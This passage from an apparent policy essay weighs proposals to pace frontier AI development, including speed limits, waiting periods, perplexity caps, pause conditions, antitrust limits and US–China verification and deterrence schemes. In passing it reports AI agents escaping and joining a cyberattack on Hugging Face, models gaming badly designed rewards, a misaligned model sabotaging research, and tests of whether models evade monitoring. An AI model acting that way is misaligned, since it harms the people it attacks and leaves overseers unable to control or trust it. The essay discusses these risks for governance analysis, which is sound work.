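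A threshold of this kind places no burden on a company until the company reaches it. But Anthropic measures its own progress, decides when it has crossed the threshold and chooses the response, so crossing it does not force the company to slow down. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of the safety policy dropped Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks.

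On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the work is not finished. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real sacrifice, but Anthropic can end it at any time.

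### What a speed limit would do

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period, and Ord mentions monthly speed limits as one possible restriction. A law could, for example, allow software quality to double at most once every four months. In the growth model's accelerating loop, each doubling would otherwise take about 76 per cent as long as the last.

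| Doubling | Months without the cap | Months with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 4 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 4 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 4 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 4 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 4 |
| All nine | about 17 | about 36 |

The first doubling is already slower than the limit, so the cap has no effect until the second. It then adds about 19 months. Roughly two-thirds of the added time falls in the last four doublings, which would otherwise take just over three months in total.

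The cap would never apply if the sceptics were right about diminishing returns, because every doubling in the fading loop takes at least 4.5 months.

Restricting the computing power used to make models more capable could slow AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check these shares. Because safety research is hard to tell from other research, companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. Any disguised work on capabilities would then help their competitors as well.

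But a fixed share slows early and late progress by the same factor. If it made every doubling take twice as long, it would add 4.5 months to the first doubling and only about two weeks to the ninth. AI Futures Project acknowledges this as a weakness, because extra time would be more valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

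Capping AI growth requires a way to measure it, and software quality has no agreed unit. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express objects that a speed limit requires "a speedometer nobody has built", since a data centre training a successor model looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes.

Amodei avoids part of this problem by limiting time instead. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. An auditor with access to the company's records could check when a model finished training and when the company began using it for that research.

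A minimum wait between generations would rule out infinite growth in a finite time, but it would not limit how much each generation improves the software. With a 90-day wait, about four generations fit into a year. If each made the software ten times as good, it would still improve 10,000-fold. Anthropic's own rule sets a 14-day wait, which would allow 26 generations a year, so for now the rule mainly gives staff time to study a new model before relying on it.

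AI Futures Project also considers a stricter version, in which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then probably get each model before it helped to build a successor. The rule would also delay a misaligned model's chance to sabotage that research. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with practice.

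### A ceiling that rises with the safeguards

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

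This design has an advantage over a speed limit because it rewards companies for making their systems safer instead of only for waiting. But it is hard to decide what counts as adequate. Amodei suggested in June that frontier models should have to pass technical tests, as aircraft do, but aviation regulators have decades of crashes and near misses to learn from.

AI Futures Project suggests a possible standard in which outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would cap that chance at, for example, 1 per cent a month. The US aviation regulator, by comparison, allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

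Even the monthly limit of 1 per cent allows a large total risk. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one takeover would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42 per cent. Over 30 months, it would be about 60 per cent. The monthly limit therefore has to become stricter when development takes longer, or slowing down could increase the total risk. AI Futures Project offers its numbers only as an example, and no assessor can yet estimate such probabilities reliably.

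### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity* as a measure that developers could share. It describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports that the logarithm of perplexity for the company's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 and then to about 2.2 or less. Over this numerically small drop, the models went from holding fluent conversations to transforming work in mathematics and computer security.

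Pachocki argues that perplexity will remain useful when other measures no longer are. Most current tests would have been pointless for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had nearly mastered the tests that suited GPT-2. Perplexity applies to all of these models. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considered it much better than computing power alone for this reason.

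On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). His main objection is that perplexity reflects only initial training, while reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used, which combine the logarithm of perplexity with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

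| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical results in initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140.

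Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure once a limit depended on it. A company could stop initial training just short of the ceiling and shift its remaining effort to reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach models to game them, so the cap could encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with larger initial training runs had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the models' greater awareness of being tested makes these scores harder to interpret.

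Comparing companies would be difficult too. Mowshowitz notes that developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, both of which change the result. If one company's tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so its model can get a worse score even if it is just as good.

Kaplan argues convincingly that perplexity should not be the only limit, and OpenAI's own graph supports this. Mowshowitz observes that perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became much more capable. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity level, so it is unclear where the next ceiling should be. Perplexity is still worth publishing because initial training has recently begun to improve quickly again, and outsiders would not otherwise see this.

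Limits on training computation have a similar weakness. Kaplan revealed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the state laws' threshold for a frontier model. He would instead combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, data on how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at AI companies. He also supports a delay before new models help to build their successors.

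### Could companies simply stop?

To pause AI development, AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers, so that they keep earning money but cannot train models. Companies could still stockpile training data and look for ways to run existing models more efficiently, so AI Futures Project regards this only as a stopgap until the government has a better rule ready.

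Under Anthropic's conditions for a pause, several well-funded developers in different countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. An agreement would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who resolves disputes. Anthropic expects that it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. It thinks one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change which developer was ahead.

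Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the June call was sincere and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. The postponed training run has since proved him wrong about a slowdown at one company, but not about a general one. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how a brake would work.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. This is hard to reconcile with the June statement, unless he meant a pause that other countries did not join. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer matters because a company that rejects even a universal pause has objections beyond the risk of losing the race.

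The end of a pause could be dangerous as well. If companies kept buying chips while development stood still, they would have far more computing power when it resumed. Two years of delayed progress might then happen in a few months, so the rules for restarting need to be designed as carefully as the pause itself.

### Would the least careful developers gain?

The most common objection is that only careful developers would slow down. Suppose the leader obeys the cap of one doubling every four months, and a rival seven months behind follows the same accelerating path without a cap. The rival would overtake the leader after about 21 months.

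A law that slowed every American company would keep them from overtaking one another, but Chinese companies could still catch up. AI Futures Project estimates that China is about four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped entirely. Chinese developers learn partly from American models and algorithms, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. The United States could also speed up again if China came too close. Because American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign spies, racing ahead might only give China better models to steal.

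These replies support a delay of months, not many years. The New Indian Express notes that Amodei wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead through export controls on chips and better security. It describes a mathematical model of a two-player race in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. In that model, the follower stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

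### Would the leaders keep their lead?

Others suspect that a slowdown would benefit whoever is ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, argues that complex rules let established companies "close the club behind them", and that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not the officials who would control it. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his first essay.

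A limit's effect on competition depends on its design. If a speed limit applies equally to everyone, a company two months behind stays two months behind. Under the cap of one doubling every four months, the leader's software would remain about 1.4 times as good as this rival's, instead of becoming about seven times as good. The cap would keep the leader ahead but stop its advantage from becoming decisive. A fixed ceiling would help competition more, because rivals could catch up while the leader waited to show that its safeguards worked.

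Officials could still misuse their power over the limits. The AI Futures Project thinks rules about computing power are less open to this misuse than judgements about risk, because it is easier to see when a government has let a favoured company break the rules.

### What would a delay cost?

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to help cure most major diseases within a decade. If slowing AI development by 19 months delayed such a cure by the same amount, many people would die who would otherwise have lived. Anyone who supports pacing has to accept those deaths or explain why there would be fewer.

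Slowing AI would probably slow medical progress by less, because AI is only one part of that progress. Anthropic pointed out in its June statement that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Existing models could also do more good during a slowdown if companies had to devote most of their chips to serving customers. Daniel Eth, a researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already travelling at 65 miles an hour.

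The drawbacks of slowing AI development depend partly on when it begins. The members of the AI Futures Project agree that aggressive pacing should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone their median forecasts in the summer of 2026 placed between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start it immediately. All of them favour a moderate trial now, because governments and companies would otherwise have to learn how to pace development during an intelligence explosion.

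### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly could qualify. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers cite public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders as evidence of an illegal agreement.

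The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed, because companies that independently reach the same decision do not break this rule. Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, and a signed list of limits would be much stronger.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which safety information companies may exchange, without protecting talks about prices or customers, but their guidance would not bind a court in a private lawsuit.

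This problem affects OpenAI's proposal most, because it depends on competitors agreeing how good their products may become. Anthropic's decision to postpone its own training run needs no agreement, and neither would a waiting period imposed by Congress, since each company would be obeying the law. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants voluntary standards as well as laws because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing very quickly.

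## What could governments agree on, and what could they prepare?

A country can slow its own AI development for some months, but over several years an unrestricted rival would probably catch up. The country might also give up progress without becoming any safer. If American companies withheld a model because it could help terrorists design a weapon, and a foreign developer released one that could do the same, the terrorists would use the foreign one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore expect that states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they can check that others are doing the same.

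The United States might not need an agreement if it could stay well ahead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that strong export controls on chips and very strong security for model weights might achieve this. AI companies do not yet have security that strong. In September 2026 President Trump put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. AI Futures Project estimated it at only four to eight months. Even a long lead would not help if the United States lost control of its own AI systems.

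### When would a state cheat?

Suppose a government gives each possible outcome a score. If both sides keep to a limit, it scores 3, and if both race, it scores 1. Racing in secret while the rival keeps to the limit scores 10, because it could bring a decisive lead. If the rival discovers the cheating, both sides race and the score is 1. With a probability p of discovery, cheating is worth on average

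10 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 10 − 9p

This is more than 3, the score for keeping to the limit, unless the chance of discovery is at least 78 per cent.

The chance of being caught needed to deter cheating falls if a secret win is worth less. A government that scored a secret win at 4 would stay honest if it had a one-in-three chance of being caught. One that feared losing control of its own systems might score a secret win at 2, which is worse than mutual restraint. It would have no reason to cheat, and would want inspections only to check that its rival wasn't cheating. Clear evidence of danger therefore makes an agreement easier to keep as well as to reach. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a threat that led even rival powers to cooperate fairly quickly.

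### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers in 1972, each could count the other's silos by satellite, because a silo is large, stays where it is and has only one purpose. After a 1987 treaty banned a class of missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gate of a Soviet factory, checking what came out.

A satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing. Chips, electricity and engineers all have ordinary uses, so a state that has a lot of them is not necessarily breaking any rule. A state also has more to gain from hiding an AI project than from hiding a missile, because a single project could put it far ahead if self-improvement accelerates, while one more missile adds little to an arsenal of thousands.

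The chips are the easiest part to count, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Most plans for verification therefore start with them.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, propose monitoring only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared project did what its owner said, and rule out undeclared projects in both known and hidden data centres. Each of the plan's six layers could in principle detect cheating without the others.

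| Layer | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they ran, for confidential analysis | Some versions are already common, but a determined state could probably get around them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, but some versions could fit existing chips |
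| Sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, to check that the declared work accounts for all of it | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Already exists |

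The technical layers need more work, as the example of sensors shows. Suppose a data centre draws 10 megawatts and its operator declares a training run that should need 7. The other 3 megawatts could be powering a secret project, or the declared run could be inefficient. To tell which, inspectors need to know how efficiently the run could have used its chips, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

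Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared training on a small cluster of computers that both sides trust. If the operator had falsified 2 per cent of the pieces, a random check of 100 pieces would expose at least one falsified piece about 87 per cent of the time. But the operator might design code and data that pass this test while doing something forbidden, and nobody yet has a reliable way to detect that.

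Using several layers raises the chance of discovery. If each layer had an independent 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch it about 88 per cent of the time, which would be enough to deter the government that scores a secret win at 10. The three layers that rely on people would catch it only about 66 per cent of the time, which would not be enough to deter that government.

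However, the layers may not be fully independent. A government that can frighten whistleblowers into silence can also tell its engineers what to say in interviews. More layers also mean more false alarms. If each had a 5 per cent chance of raising one in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 26 per cent. A false alarm could destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any verification device that can also switch chips off, for instance by requiring several parties to approve its use.

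The personnel layers could provide some assurance with fairly little preparation. The hardware layers need new designs, testing by people who try to defeat them, and adoption by chipmakers. That will probably take years, so governments that may want a treaty in 2029 have to pay for the research now.

Better software would make cheating easier. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, a project that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in two years, and might then be too small for inspectors to notice. An agreement could instead restrict what AI systems are used for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions a ban on using them for AI research that could trigger uncontrolled development. Licences built into the hardware might detect the forbidden code, but that again depends on chips nobody can yet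 fully trust.

Verification could have benefits besides making a treaty possible. The United States now restricts sales of advanced chips to whole countries because it cannot see how buyers use them. Baker and colleagues suggest that if it could, American companies might sell more chips without helping foreign armies. China would then have a commercial reason to accept inspections.

### Sabotage instead of trust

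States that cannot verify restraint might try to enforce it with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a situation in which each major power can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, so none dares to make one. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival start a destabilising project might disrupt it with a cyberattack or, if that failed, threaten to bomb the data centre.

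Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that they are calling for attacks on foreign AI facilities. They compare themselves to the analysts who explained nuclear deterrence without advocating nuclear war. That is a fair reply to the charge of warmongering, but they also propose to build a stable system out of threats to attack AI facilities, so it matters whether such a system would work.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails on timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a state can retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival succeeds. In the growth model's accelerating loop, the last four of the nine doublings improve the software 16-fold in just over three months. A government that took six weeks to notice them, four weeks to agree on what it had seen and another four to prepare a response would be ready at about the time the last doubling ended. Uncertainty might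 still deter some projects, because a state that doesn't know what would provoke its rival has a reason to be careful, but it could also lead a nervous government to attack a harmless data centre.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) broadly favours deterrence, because mutual threats slow both sides down whereas a race speeds them up. But it considers a permanent halt implausible and warns that the threats could escalate into war. The danger would grow if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, since only the threat of missiles would remain. Security that protects a company's models from thieves also removes the mildest way for a rival government to stop a project.

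Deterrence also works only against projects that the other side can find, so it gives states a reason to hide theirs. That could undermine verification, because a government that declared its data centres to inspectors would be giving its rival a list of targets. A treaty would probably have to combine inspections with a promise not to attack declared sites. India and Pakistan have a similar agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992.

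MAIM is therefore more convincing as a reason to negotiate than as a replacement for an agreement. If both sides know that a secret project could provoke an attack, both have more reason to agree to inspections.

### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit it. A 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to try again. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

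Later that month both governments announced the dialogue in writing, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Neither announcement defines an incident or gives a starting date for the channel. The channel was not yet operating in mid-November, and the two sides were relying mainly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

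Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. The next day Trump told reporters that the two countries would "do some joint guardrails", but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

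Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. It also reports that Trump named superintelligence as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

| Subject | Who announced it | Form | Status |
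|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments | Written | First session in September, with the next due by the end of November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | Written | Not operational in mid-November |
| Keeping AI under human control | China | Written record of Xi's remarks | A statement of what both countries should do, not a joint commitment |
| Joint guardrails | Trump | Oral | No details |
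| Humans in military decisions | Bessent | Oral | In no written statement released after the talks |

If Bessent's account is right, the military understanding goes further than one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a person could be "involved" in a decision without really making it, like an officer who has twenty seconds to approve each target a machine selects.

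China's official statements now treat loss of control as a real danger. In 2025 the second version of its national AI safety framework made preventing it a governing principle, and Xi has raised it directly with an American president. China may still not accept limits on its own developers. It wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, and said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

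Any early guardrails will therefore probably be narrow. Bessent has mentioned protocols for AI agents that nobody can control, and for cyber and biological weapons capabilities that might reach terrorists or criminals. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also favour a modest exchange of technical practices over anything like an arms-control deal, and would exclude export controls. This is a sensible start because neither country gains when an agent escapes or a terrorist gets help with a virus. But exchanging technical practices would not slow AI development.

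### Would an incident channel have helped in July?

Suppose agents from an American company's hacking test break into a hospital network in Shanghai. The Chinese government sees an attack coming from American computers. The US government could use the channel to explain that no official had ordered the attack and to share details that would help the hospital lock the agents out.

To do that, Washington would have to know what had happened. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI connected the attack to them nine days later. With the same delay in the Shanghai case, American officials might have had nothing to tell Beijing for more than a week. The speed of an international channel is therefore limited by companies' internal monitoring and by the rules that require them to report incidents to their own governments.

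China might also doubt the explanation, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Chan and colleagues recommend that countries share incidents routinely and develop norms for reporting early warning signs. If each side had already reported several small, embarrassing accidents that the other could check, its account of a large one would be easier to believe.

### Plan A

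The most ambitious proposal for an agreement between the two countries is "Plan A", from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence until 2040, when developers would otherwise have built it in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, stressed in a July 2026 interview that Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the plan's central claim is that governing superintelligence requires a treaty on computing power, and that voluntary promises by companies are not enough.

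Counting chips would become a less reliable control over a ten-year delay. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed to build a dangerous system by two-thirds every year, the requirement would fall about 59,000-fold over the decade, and a project that needed 100,000 chips in 2030 would need two in 2040. Progress would probably be slower if companies could not run large experiments, but governments would still have to restrict research into better algorithms, which would be much harder for inspectors to monitor than data centres.

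Governments might instead try to dismantle the chip industry, but that could make hidden projects more dangerous. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain its owner little if monitored projects had ten million in total, but it would have no competition if nobody else had any. This is a good reason to keep some AI development going under supervision during a long delay.

The larger obstacle is political. A commenter in the online discussion *AI 2040 Plan A thread* doubted that such an unusual document would persuade policymakers. In November 2026 the two governments had not yet opened an incident channel, and a treaty on computing power would require each to admit the other's inspectors to its most valuable data centres. For now, Plan A is more useful as a list of what such a treaty would need, because governments could fund verification research before they agree on anything else.

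### Preparing without a treaty

An intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. The normal process can be slow. In 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios for 2030, but it did not publish them until April 2025. It published an updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026.

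Chan and colleagues suggest emergency plans for severe disruption to jobs, international instability and loss of control over AI systems. They also suggest that governments work out with data-centre operators how to pause particular research workloads. A useful plan would specify who can order a pause outside working hours, what evidence that person needs, how the operator can verify the order, and when it expires.

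War games can reveal gaps in these plans. One team might play the White House, another the Chinese government and a third an AI company whose agents have escaped. The organisers could then simulate a power cut in a Chinese city and see whether anyone thinks to use the incident channel. They might find that two ministries each expected the other to make the call. The five scenarios in CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* could serve as starting points. They differ partly in whether automated research makes AI capabilities grow rapidly. A game will not show what real leaders would do, because the players know that nobody will die.

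Governments could also make decisions faster by using AI to summarise reports and draft options. That would save little time if officials then had to wait months for a new law. A legislature could instead pass a law in advance that grants emergency powers when, for example, independent auditors report that AI progress has reached five times its earlier pace. These powers would be tempting to abuse, so they should expire after a few weeks unless the legislature renews them.

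Besides passing laws, governments could fund better medical defences against AI-enabled biological threats, as Chan and colleagues recommend. In the earlier example of monthly virus releases, about 13 viruses were spreading without a vaccine at any time, mainly because each vaccine took twelve months to make and administer. If spare factories and trained staff cut that to three months, about four would be spreading without one.

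### Keeping checks on governments that use AI

A government that adopts AI quickly could weaken the institutions that are supposed to check it, even without meaning to. Suppose a ministry uses AI to draft 500 regulations a month, while parliament's staff can read only 50. Parliament keeps all its legal powers but no longer knows what most of the regulations contain.

Chan and colleagues suggest buying AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches of government. Parliament and the courts would need their own budgets and contracts for these tools; otherwise the executive could switch them off during a dispute. Chan and colleagues also want citizens and civil society to have timely access to AI systems that can help them detect, document and challenge unlawful uses.

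Governments could also publish key information about the AI systems they use, including the written specifications of how those systems should behave. People could then see whether a tax agency's system had instructions to treat the ruling party's donors differently. But a specification doesn't show whether a system has a secret loyalty or fails to follow its rules, so independent testers would need access to the system itself.

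Legal and institutional safeguards like these can take years to establish. If AI progress sped up sharply in 2027 or 2028, a legislature that had not started on them would probably have only the tools and access the executive chose to give it.
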